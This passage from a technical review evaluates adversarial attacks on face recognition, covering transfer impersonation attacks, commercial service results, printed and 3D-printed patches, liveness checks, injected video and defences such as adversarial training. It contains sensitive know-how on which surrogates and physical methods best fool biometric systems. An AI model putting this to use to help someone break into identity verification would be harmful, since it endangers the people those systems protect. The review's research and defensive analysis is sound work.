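| Xiao and colleagues, GenAP | ArcFace | CosFace | Impersonation | Best accuracy on LFW | 58.3% |
| Deb and colleagues, AdvFaces | FaceNet | ArcFace | Impersonation / dodging | FMR 1 in 1,000 | 24.3% / 64.5% |
| Khedr and colleagues, SAA-StarGAN | ArcFace | Nine recognisers | Impersonation | FMR 1 in 1,000 | 27.6% to 80.5% |
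| Zhong and Deng | Three models of one design | Face++ | Impersonation | FMR 1 in 1,000 / 1 in 100,000 | 80.5–86.5% / 51.9–68.5% |
| Kaznacheev and colleagues, GaP | ArcFace (scores only) | FaceNet | Dodging | The paper's own cut-off | 86.4% |
| Kim and colleagues | One local recogniser | Amazon CompareFaces | Impersonation with a chosen attribute | Service score 0.8 / 0.99 | 22–63% / 1–7% |
| Wang and colleagues, SAP-DIFF | FaceNet / FaceNet, ArcFace and CosFace | Face++ | Impersonation | Not given with the result | 3.5% / 75.5% |

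A threshold chosen for the best accuracy on LFW has no fixed FMR. SAP-DIFF's three test recognisers each exceed 99% accuracy on LFW's 6,000 standard pairs, so each makes fewer than 60 errors. The FMR could be close to zero, and would be below 2% even if every error were a false match.

The rows don't form a ranking. Yang and colleagues' 2021 attack reached 65.2% on FaceNet, slightly higher than Adv-TGD's 63.4% in 2026, even though it used one surrogate and faint pixel changes. But they measured this on LFW photographs with a single target person, and the two papers may have used different copies of FaceNet.

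Comparison tables within a paper can mix experiments too. SAP-DIFF uses 500 pairs from each dataset, so every success rate should be a multiple of 0.2%. Its entries for GenAP include 58.25% and 65.75%, which 500 pairs can't produce. Both are possible with 400 pairs, the number used in the GenAP paper, which also reports 58.25% for CosFace. These entries probably come from the older paper, so the two attacks weren't evaluated on the same test.

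### Four familiar recognisers

Researchers mostly test recent diffusion attacks on IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. Google researchers published FaceNet in 2015, using the company's older Inception design. The other three designs date from around 2018. IR152 and IRSE50 are residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, and MobileFace is a small network for phones.

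The publicly available copies of IR152 and IRSE50 were usually trained on MS1M, a cleaned version of a celebrity photograph collection that Microsoft released in 2016 and later withdrew. The main text of DiffAttack names the four models but not their training data. If the surrogates and the attacked recogniser were trained on the same photographs, the surrogates probably share more weaknesses with it than with a commercial system.

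The high success rates on CelebA-HQ don't seem to be due to the recognisers having seen the test people during training. They may have seen some of them, since CelebA-HQ consists of celebrity photos. But FFHQ contains mostly Flickr photos of ordinary people, and Adv-TGD's success rates there are within 2 percentage points of its rates on CelebA-HQ for every recogniser.

The difference between recogniser designs looks more important. On LADN, *Adv-TGD* again improves on DiffAM for IR152 (90.8% against 66.7%) but not for FaceNet (65.7% against 66.2%). FaceNet is the oldest of the four recognisers, so its resistance has more to do with how it differs from the surrogates than with its strength.

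Neither Adv-TGD nor DiffAttack reports success rates for a stronger, more recent recogniser, although open ones exist. *Adversarial Latent Diffusion Distillation for One-Step Identity Swapping* (Shchekotov, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) uses a 100-layer network trained on Glint360K, a 2021 dataset, and a 50-layer network trained on WebFace600K. The 50-layer network performs well overall and across demographic groups. Both are ArcFace-style residual networks, so they resemble some of the usual surrogates, but adding them to the benchmark would at least test attacks on recognisers trained on different data. A more accurate recogniser won't necessarily resist attacks better.

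### Does the picture still show the source person?

A recogniser that matches an altered face to the target person may be wrong, or it may be right if the face now looks like that person. Image-quality scores can't distinguish these cases.

Adv-TGD's PSNR of 28.18 decibels means a typical pixel difference of about 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, and DiffAttack's 24.54 means about 15. Brightening a photograph could produce the same difference without changing who is in it, while a slightly different nose and jaw might barely change the PSNR. Structural similarity compares brightness, contrast and local patterns, which stay mostly the same when a new face has the original's pose, lighting and background. A set of genuine photographs of other people could also have a very good FID.

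Ahmadieh and Karimian require the adversarial image to be "visually indistinguishable" from the source, and their formal definition limits how much the two may differ. Their loss doesn't include that limit, so only the starting image, the moderate noise level and the short optimisation of 45 steps restrict how much the face changes.

Adv-TGD's pictures show the drift. The paper describes a search that first changes the face's geometry and then refines the jawline, eye shape and skin texture to match the target. Pasting this face back into the original photograph restores the surroundings but not the person's identity.

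Some of the attack's transfer may therefore come from an ordinary face swap, which puts one person's face into another person's photograph. Different recognisers should match a good swap to the target for the same reason they match two real photographs of one person. In that case, high transfer is evidence that the face resembles the target, but little evidence of a weakness in the recognisers.

Human observers could settle much of this, but few researchers have asked them whether two pictures show the same person. Kakizaki and Yoshida did, but without unaltered pairs for comparison, and Adv-Diffusion's participants judged only how the images looked. A better study would pair each altered face with a different photograph of the source person and with one of the target person, and include unaltered pairs to measure the observers' ordinary error rate. Friends of the source person would be better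 judges than strangers, who often make mistakes when matching unfamiliar faces.

An easier check would be to report an independent recogniser's similarity scores between the attack image and both the source and the target. A high target score with a low source score would still be ambiguous, because either a transferable adversarial image or a successful face swap could produce that result. A high source score would be more informative, because it would show that the attack had failed to hide the person from that recogniser.

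### Bias in face-swap scores

Face-swap research has a related measurement problem. Shchekotov and colleagues trained a fast face swapper called ALADDIN and found that the usual tests favour methods trained against the recogniser that scores them. Face swappers commonly train with the same basic loss as an impersonation attack, with the person whose identity they insert in the role of the target. (Face-swap papers call that person the "source".)

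The table shows the average similarity between the swapped face and the inserted person, as measured by three recognisers. An asterisk marks the recogniser used to train each method.

| Face swapper | IRSE50, trained on MS1M | 100 layers, trained on Glint360K | 50 layers, trained on WebFace600K |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFace | 0.64* | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| InfoSwap | 0.58* | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| ALADDIN | 0.53 | 0.51* | 0.48 |

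REFace leads ALADDIN by 0.11 with the first recogniser as scorer, but trails it by 0.09 with the last. Part of REFace's fall from 0.64 to 0.39 could reflect a difference in scale between the two recognisers, since ALADDIN, which trained against neither, also falls, by 0.05. The remaining drop of about 0.20 probably comes from REFace fitting the recogniser it trained against.

Attack papers that exclude the attacked recogniser from their surrogates avoid the most direct form of this bias. A weaker form can remain when the attacked recogniser is closely related to the surrogates, because an attack fitted to the surrogates is then partly fitted to it as well. ALADDIN's test has the same limitation, as its training and scoring recognisers are both ArcFace-style networks.

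Ordinary face swaps can also transfer well. Shchekotov and colleagues used the WebFace600K recogniser to rank 1,000 candidate faces by their similarity to each swapped image. The inserted person came first 88.8% of the time for REFace and 96.3% for this version of ALADDIN, although neither was trained against that recogniser. These rates aren't comparable with an ASR at a fixed threshold, and the candidates included the photograph that guided the swap. Still, they are high for methods that aren't designed to deceive a recogniser while keeping the original person's appearance.

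A face swapper would therefore be a useful control in the four-recogniser benchmark, but the comparison tables in *Adv-TGD* and DiffAttack don't include one. If a swapper matched the target as often as an attack did, the attack would need some other advantage, such as keeping the source person recognisable to human viewers. Sumsub, an identity-verification company, supported the ALADDIN research and wants realistic swaps for testing its defences. As Biometric Update's *Biometric defenses put to the test with faster AI face-swap model* points out, the ALADDIN study evaluates swapped images and doesn't demonstrate an attack on a live verification system.

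### One patch attack on three services

SAP-DIFF uses a diffusion model to design a patch shaped like a face mask. It starts from a blend of the source and target faces in latent space, then steers the patch away from the source's features and towards the target's. Software fits the patch to a three-dimensional model of the source face. The attack reaches success rates of 93% to 98% on ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet, with an average of 11 to 54 queries per successful image.

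The attack behind those headline rates is not query-free, and it is doubtful whether it is black-box. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacked model returns its embeddings, which commercial services generally don't. Their printed algorithm also takes the gradient of a loss that includes the attacked model's embedding of the patched face. Computing that gradient exactly requires the model's weights, and a few dozen queries are far too few to estimate it over thousands of latent values. The rates are best compared with other attacks' success rates on their own surrogate models.

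The transfer test on commercial services is more informative. It included Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud service) and iFLYTEK (another Chinese AI company). Wang and colleagues first made patches with FaceNet alone, then with FaceNet, ArcFace and CosFace together, averaging the three similarities in the attack loss.

| Surrogates | Face++ | Aliyun | iFLYTEK |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 3.5% | 0% | 6.0% |
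| FaceNet, ArcFace and CosFace | 75.5% | 5.5% | 19.5% |

The paper doesn't give the number of images alongside these results, but every rate is a multiple of 0.5%, which is consistent with 200 images per service. If so, the true success rate on Aliyun could be as high as about 1.5%, even though no attack succeeded. The differences between services in the bottom row are much too large to be due to chance.

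FaceNet was probably a poor surrogate for this attack. When Wang and colleagues put patches made for one face on 500 other faces, FaceNet accepted 99.2% of them as the target person, compared with 73.0% for ArcFace. FaceNet evidently responds to the patch almost regardless of who is wearing it. A search guided only by FaceNet can exploit that weakness, so it may not find features that other recognisers share. In GenAP's experiments, pasting in the target's features without a surrogate succeeded more often on Face++ and Aliyun than SAP-DIFF's single-surrogate patches did, though the patch shape was different and the thresholds may have been too.

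Wang and colleagues didn't test patches made with ArcFace or CosFace alone, so much of the improvement on Face++ could come from adding one better surrogate rather than from the ensemble itself. GenAP's success rate on Face++ nearly tripled when ArcFace replaced FaceNet as its only surrogate.

### Why services differ

Wang and colleagues suggest that Face++ may use an architecture similar to those in their ensemble, but the company's model is private and several other explanations fit the results equally well. Each service crops and aligns the photograph in its own way, which can shift or blur the pattern before the recogniser processes it. Services also differ in their training photographs and their thresholds for declaring a match.

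GenAP's impersonation attacks succeeded less often on Aliyun than on Face++, while its dodging attacks succeeded more often. A stricter match threshold on Aliyun would have both effects, which suggests that the threshold contributes to the difference. If the threshold is the reason, Aliyun's lower impersonation rate doesn't mean that its recogniser is harder to mislead, because the adversarial images may have moved its embeddings as far as they moved Face++'s.

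Which service is easiest to fool can also change with the surrogate. iFLYTEK was the easiest of the three with patches made on FaceNet, but Face++ was by far the easiest with patches made on the ensemble. An attacker therefore can't use a simple conversion factor to predict the success rate on one service from the rate measured on another. The ensemble's average over the three services, 33.5%, isn't representative of any of them.

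Confidence scores are even harder to compare, since each provider uses its own scale. Zhong and Deng used Face++'s thresholds to report success rates, so the later papers that give only scores could have done the same.

### Repeating a test on a changing service

Researchers can rerun an experiment on an open recogniser if they have the same weights, photographs and threshold, but on a commercial service they can repeat only the request. The provider may have replaced the model, changed how it crops faces or adjusted the score scale, and customers may be unable to return to the earlier version. A new version can perform differently, and NIST advises identity services to retest their biometric algorithms on the provider's update schedule.

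Impersonation attacks on Face++ succeeded more than 80% of the time for Zhong and Deng in 2020 (at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000), about a third of the time for GenAP in 2021 and three quarters of the time for SAP-DIFF in 2025. The attacks, surrogates and photographs were all different, so we can't tell from these figures whether Face++ became harder or easier to fool. A failed replication would also be hard to interpret, because the original result might have been wrong or the service might have changed.

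Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by reporting the test date, the threshold and, if the provider discloses it, the version of the service. They could also submit a fixed set of genuine pairs, unrelated pairs and older attack images along with the new ones. A change in the fixed set's scores would show that the service had changed, and researchers could compare the older and newer attacks under the same conditions. Without such a set, a commercial success rate applies only to one service on the day of the test.

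## Printed attacks, liveness checks and defences

Most of the success rates so far come from image files that researchers sent straight to a recogniser. An impostor at a door or a locked phone has to show the altered face to a camera, and the system often checks that a live person is present as well as that the face matches.

### From file to camera

Printing alters an adversarial pattern because printers can't reproduce every colour in an image file. Room lighting also shifts the colours and adds shadows, and turning the head stretches part of the pattern and hides another. The camera adjusts exposure and colour, and often sharpens and compresses the picture. An object over the eyes can also shift the facial points that software uses for cropping, so the recogniser may receive the pattern at a different position and scale from those the attacker optimised for.

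These obstacles also limit which attacks can work in person. Someone can wear a printed pattern over part of their face, but they can't physically reproduce the slight changes to the jaw and eyes in an Adv-TGD image. A whole-face image has to be shown to the camera on paper or a screen, which liveness checks are built to detect, or sent to the software without passing through the camera. Physical tests have therefore concentrated on patches.

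Xiao and colleagues tested GenAP on one volunteer, who wore printed eyeglass frames designed to impersonate three target people. For each target, they filmed him from the front and picked 100 video frames at random. They had used ArcFace to guide the attack. The table gives the average cosine similarity to the target on two recognisers that the attack did not use.

| Recogniser | Attack | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
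|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace | Pixel patch | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| CosFace | GenAP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| FaceNet | Pixel patch | 0.23 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| FaceNet | GenAP | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

GenAP scored higher in five of the six comparisons and fractionally lower in the other (target 1 on FaceNet). That suggests its advantage over pixel patches can survive printing, but the test didn't measure successful entry. Xiao and colleagues give no threshold for these scores and no similarity for the volunteer's bare face. The open recognisers in Kim and colleagues' tests had thresholds between 0.18 and 0.24, which some of these averages would pass and others wouldn't. The 100 frames also show the same man in the same frame, so they are closer to one attempt than to 100. (The GaP forehead patch had ten volunteers, but its goal was dodging.)

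### Pose, lighting and three dimensions

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) built a simulator, described in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, because tests on a handful of volunteers are hard to repeat. It reconstructs a 3D face from a single photograph, adds the patch and renders the result at angles of up to 15 degrees and under varied lighting. The table shows impersonation rates on CosFace for simulated LFW faces, with ArcFace as the surrogate.

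| Attack | Head tilted up or down | Head turned sideways | Lighting varied | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel patch with momentum | 9.0% | 11.1% | 11.3% | 3.1% |
| GenAP | 27.9% | 37.8% | 41.1% | 14.9% |
| Face3DAdv | 32.3% | 42.3% | 47.1% | 19.7% |

When all conditions varied at once, GenAP's success rate on CosFace fell to about half its lowest rate for any single condition, though it still fooled ArcFace 69% of the time. Small changes in pose can evidently make an image fail on an unseen recogniser that it would otherwise pass. The size of the drop depends on the recogniser. On FaceNet, GenAP's success rate was 27% with everything varied and 29% to 32% otherwise.

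Yang and colleagues' Face3DAdv attack optimises the patch over many simulated poses and lighting conditions, much as other attacks use random transformations. In the simulator, this raised the success rate against CosFace by only 4 to 6 percentage points. In a physical test with five volunteers, the attack fooled CosFace 65% to 72% of the time, depending on which condition varied, compared with 42% to 58% for GenAP.

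Yang and colleagues don't name the surrogate they used for the physical test. In the simulator, Face3DAdv fooled CosFace 32% to 47% of the time with another recogniser as the surrogate and 87% to 99% of the time with CosFace's own gradients. The physical success rates fall between these two ranges. Since real conditions would normally weaken an attack, the physical test probably used CosFace's own gradients. If so, the volunteers' results are not evidence of transfer.

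The same test included a commercial liveness service, which passed Face3DAdv 85.5% of the time and GenAP 5.1%. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that the 3D version barely changes the depth of the face. A GenAP frame that fooled the recogniser about half the time would therefore have failed almost every time against a system that also used this liveness service.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested complete systems in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*. Their attack, AT3D, produces a 3D-printed piece that covers part of the face. It searches the coefficients of a statistical model of face shape and colour, for the same reason that GenAP searches a generator's latent space. In a digital test with ArcFace as the surrogate and a piece around the eyes, AT3D fooled one commercial service 53.8% of the time, compared with 28.0%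 for a method that moved the points of the 3D surface directly. Part of that gap comes from AT3D's easier search, since the direct method fooled even ArcFace only 63.3% of the time, against 96.5% for AT3D.

Yang and colleagues tested the physical attack on 50 attacker-target pairs. On three commercial recognition services, each with its own scale, the average similarity scores rose from 22 to 82, from about 9 to 84 and from 24 to 75. Four liveness services accepted 46, 48, 41 and 48 of the 50 as live.

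Complete systems, which combine recognition with liveness checks, were harder to fool. Yang and colleagues tested AT3D on two phones and two access control systems, all anonymised. It succeeded in 23 of 50 attempts on one device and in 6, 7 and 3 out of 10 on the others. Ten attempts are too few to rank the devices, as 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The results also don't show whether the recogniser or the liveness check stopped the failed attempts. The researchers submitted images to the liveness services, whereas the devices had their own sensors.

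These are still the strongest physical results among the transfer attacks described here, and a success rate of almost half on one device is a serious failure for that device. It is less clear how much of that success is due to adversarial optimisation, because the printed piece contains much of the target's own facial structure and the physical tests don't include an ordinary, unoptimised copy of the same region. A good mask of the target might have passed some of the same checks.

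### Liveness checks

The technical term for a liveness check is presentation attack detection. An active check requires the user to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive one analyses the ordinary picture or video. Testers measure two error rates: the share of attacks accepted as live and the share of genuine users rejected.

The most useful independent figures come from the US Department of Homeland Security's Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), which tested 6 active and 12 passive systems. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, three active systems met the required limit for accepted attacks, but only one passive system did. Eight passive systems met the limit for rejecting genuine users, so most passive systems were convenient for genuine users but accepted too many attacks.

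The successful passive system, from Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit. A buyer can infer little about how many attacks a service stops from the fact that it has liveness detection.

None of the accounts of RIVR mentions adversarial faces. SC Media's *DHS ramps up fight against deepfake ID fraud* lists deepfakes, synthetic media, masks and digital displays. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* refers to three classes of attack, A, B and C. Facephi, a vendor in the department's earlier liveness test, describes that test's classes as prints and screens, then paper masks and video, then specialised attacks. The last class is vague, and its meaning may have changed for RIVR, but there is no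 basis for reading the 1.7% as an error rate for adversarial patches.

The rate could well differ, because a person wearing adversarial glasses is alive. A check for movement or facial depth can work perfectly and still pass the wearer, so the system has to detect the glasses themselves. An adversarial face on a screen is not live, and although its pattern can fool the recogniser, nothing in it is designed to hide the screen.

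An adaptive attacker could optimise against a surrogate liveness check as well as a surrogate recogniser. Face3DAdv and AT3D don't include a liveness check in their attack losses and rely on the printed object's shape, so their pass rates aren't an upper limit on what such an attacker could achieve. NIST (2023) evaluated passive, software-only checks on ordinary 2D images, so its results don't carry over to a phone with depth or infrared sensors.

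### Injected video

Liveness checks rely on the picture coming from the camera. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's output with a file or video stream, so an adversarial face reaches the software without damage from printing or lighting. Defenders respond by checking the source of the video. They can look for signs of a virtual camera or modified app, require hardware attestation from the device, and compare the user's movements with an unpredictable prompt.

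Fooling a face recogniser doesn't help an attacker pass a check on where the image came from. An attacker who controls the device may defeat such a check, but that is a device security problem. The face attacks described earlier provide no evidence about these checks, because the researchers sent files to open models or to interfaces that accept files. A service that lets customers upload a photograph has no camera to protect, so it depends more on the recogniser for defence.

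### Training a recogniser on edited faces

Adversarial training teaches a recogniser the correct answer for attack images generated during training. The recognisers that Kim and colleagues tested had been trained this way on pixel noise, which leaves a face's features in place, and they rejected about half or more of genuine pairs at a strict threshold. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) instead trained recognisers on semantic edits, which change visible features such as age, expression or pose.

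That requires an attack fast enough to run thousands of times. Theirs, BoundStyle, first finds a StyleGAN3 latent code l that reproduces the photograph. It then looks for the change δ that makes this similarity as small as possible:

sim( F(C(G(l + δ))), F(C(x_e)) ), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β

Here G is the generator, C crops and aligns the face, F is the recogniser and β limits the size of the edit. Since x_e is another photograph of the same person, the goal is dodging. BoundStyle takes about 8 seconds per image, compared with 79 seconds for DiffPrivate, a diffusion attack intended to protect privacy.

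The defence, StyleAT, starts from a trained recogniser and fine-tunes it with a weak version of BoundStyle that takes 3 steps instead of 30. It minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ₁·L_clean + λ₂·L_edited + λ₃·L_noise

The first uses ordinary photographs and preserves normal accuracy. The second uses BoundStyle's edits, and the third adds pixel noise to those edits, because Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate hides faint noise among its visible changes. Each loss has the same form:

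max( 0, sim(a, n) − sim(a, p) + μ )

Here a is the embedding of the clean or attacked photograph, p is the embedding of another photograph of the same person, and n is the embedding of the most similar photograph of someone else in the training batch. The loss is zero once a is closer to p than to n by a margin μ. Training one recogniser took four days on eight graphics processors, after about nine processor-days of preparation.

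The table shows the share of genuine pairs that each recogniser accepted before and after StyleAT. The attacker had full access to the recogniser in every test, and the threshold gave an FMR of 1 in 100.

| Photographs and attack | ResNet, before / after | RepVGG, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| LFW, unaltered | 99.1% / 99.5% | 99.1% / 99.5% |
| LFW, BoundStyle, β = 2 | 70.8% / 84.3% | 69.4% / 84.7% |
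| LFW, BoundStyle, β = 3 | 39.5% / 50.7% | 40.5% / 54.3% |
| LFW, strongest DiffPrivate | 33.8% / 47.2% | 38.0% / 50.0% |
| VGG-Face, unaltered | 100% / 100% | 100% / 99.4% |
| VGG-Face, BoundStyle, β = 2 | 59.6% / 65.4% | 60.3% / 69.9% |
| VGG-Face, BoundStyle, β = 3 | 34.6% / 35.3% | 32.0% / 35.7% |
| VGG-Face, strongest DiffPrivate | 17.4% / 18.1% | 17.4% / 20.6% |

StyleAT helps most against moderate edits on LFW. Its gain against the strongest edits almost disappears on VGG-Face. The improvement against DiffPrivate on LFW is encouraging because the recognisers were not trained on that attack.

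StyleAT doesn't appear to reduce accuracy on unaltered photographs, but the test could hardly have detected a reduction. It used only 216 LFW pairs and 156 VGG-Face pairs, and each difference in accuracy amounts to a single pair. Shapira and colleagues also didn't test stricter thresholds, so a bank that works at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 can't tell from these figures how many more customers it would reject with StyleAT. They didn't test impersonation either, which would matter more to the bank.

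The defence looks much better when the attacker has only the undefended version of the recogniser. In that case, acceptance of genuine pairs rose by up to 33.3 percentage points against BoundStyle and 50.9 against DiffPrivate, though the paper's introduction gives lower maximums of 28.6 and 46.3. A query-free attacker is in a similar position but usually has a less closely related surrogate. Such an attacker could adapt by training a surrogate with StyleAT and attacking that. Shapira and colleagues don't report this test, but their results with full access show that an informed attacker can remove much of the gain.

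### What a transfer score measures

Shapira and colleagues also measured how well the two attacks transfer among seven undefended recognisers. For images made on recogniser i, the score is

T_i = (1/6) Σ ASR_ij / ASR_ii

where ASR_ij is the success rate on recogniser j and the sum runs over the other six. Averaging over all seven surrogates gives T, the ratio of black-box to white-box success. A value of 1 would mean that the attack worked equally well on recognisers it had never touched. BoundStyle scored 0.76 on LFW and 0.86 on VGG-Face, compared with 0.43 and 0.68 for DiffPrivate.

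These high scores come from the strongest edits, which may leave the person hard to recognise. In a user study, Shapira and colleagues showed 181 participants pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. For unaltered pairs of the same person, about 85% of answers were correct. With BoundStyle edits, this fell to 64.8% at β = 1, 48.2% at β = 2 and 33.2% at β = 3.

Undefended recognisers did better than that, still accepting about 46% of the genuine pairs on LFW and 37% on VGG-Face at β = 3, even though the attack had access to their gradients. The comparison is rough, since people and recognisers may differ in how readily they accept strangers. But as with Adv-TGD, much of the transfer at this strength may come from changing who the picture appears to show.

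Shared training data could also have raised the scores, because Shapira and colleagues took the recognisers from one public collection and say the pre-training photographs are part of the MS-Celeb-1M dataset.

### Purification, detection and ensembles

Diffusion purification cleans the recogniser's input without changing the recogniser. One such defence, DiffPure, adds noise to the photograph to mask faint adversarial patterns, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. In Shapira and colleagues' tests against attackers unaware of the defence, DiffPure raised acceptance of genuine pairs by up to 36.6 percentage points under the DiffPrivate attack but lowered acceptance by up to 6 points under BoundStyle.

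The two attacks change images at different frequencies, which helps explain this difference. More than 90% of the energy in BoundStyle's changes lies at low frequencies, within about half the range that DiffPrivate's changes occupy. An older nose or a different head pose is part of a plausible face, so a diffusion model tends to leave it in place. JPEG compression, blurring and similar filters show the same pattern, with gains of up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate and no more than 6 against BoundStyle. For unrestricted adversarial faces, purification therefore mainly removes changes that an attack with a good generator can succeed without.

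An attacker can also adapt by including purification in the search. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that attacks designed this way reduced the measured robustness of purification on ordinary image classifiers. Shapira and colleagues did not test DiffPure against such an attack on faces.

Detection means flagging an image as synthetic or edited, as deepfake detectors do. Shapira and colleagues point out that flagging an image doesn't identify the person in it, and that rejecting every edited photograph would also reject users with harmless beauty filters. The second objection is stronger for social media than for identity checks, where a service can reasonably ask for an unedited picture. Detectors also tend to do worse on images from generators they weren't trained on. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not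 Easily Detected*, defeated all ten detection methods they examined by adding the detector to the attack's objective. A query-free attacker would need the attack to transfer to the detector as well as to the face recognition system.

An operator can also require several recognisers to agree on a match, so that an impostor has to fool all of them. Two independent recognisers that each accept 60% of attack images would both accept only 36%. The benefit is smaller in practice because recognisers share weaknesses, which is also why attacks transfer between them. The same rule makes dodging easier, because only one recogniser has to fail to match the face. To counter dodging, the operator would instead have to accept a match from any recogniser, which increases false matches.

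Attackers already use ensembles of surrogate models, so they have an obvious way to prepare for a defence that combines several face recognisers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke several ensemble defences for image classifiers, with full access to the models. It is an open question how well an ensemble of face recognisers with different designs and training photographs would resist unrestricted faces. Hiding match scores can't stop a query-free attack, and raising the match threshold makes the system reject more genuine matches.

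### Photographs that stay online

Better defences work against people who alter their photographs to avoid surveillance, because someone tracking them can save a posted picture and run it through each new recogniser that comes out.

The best-known version of this argument is *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020), which proposed adding small changes to the photographs a person posts, so that a tracker who trains a recogniser on them learns the wrong features for that person. The recogniser should then fail to identify the person in later, unaltered photographs. This is data poisoning because it works through the tracker's training data, whereas the attacks described earlier alter the photograph that the recogniser has to match. Shan and colleagues reported protection rates above 95%, and 100% against the commercial services they tested.

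Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) replied with *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. They showed that a tracker can wait for newer recognisers, which can undo the protection of pictures collected earlier. A tracker with access to the protection tool can also use it to alter photographs of other people, then train a recogniser to identify people despite the changes. The user can't respond by improving the tool, because the tracker already has the old pictures.

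Photographs altered to evade matching have the same timing problem, although the mechanism differs. StyleAT provides some direct evidence from tests on LFW. The photographs were protected with the strongest DiffPrivate edits, made against an undefended RepVGG recogniser. That recogniser matched 38.0% of them to another picture of the same person, while a version hardened with StyleAT matched 88.9% of the same photographs.

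Heavier editing is a poor solution because many friends might fail to recognise the user in a picture that a hardened recogniser still matches. Participants in the user study recognised the person in only 47% of pairs with DiffPrivate edits of that strength, though their pairs also included VGG-Face photographs.
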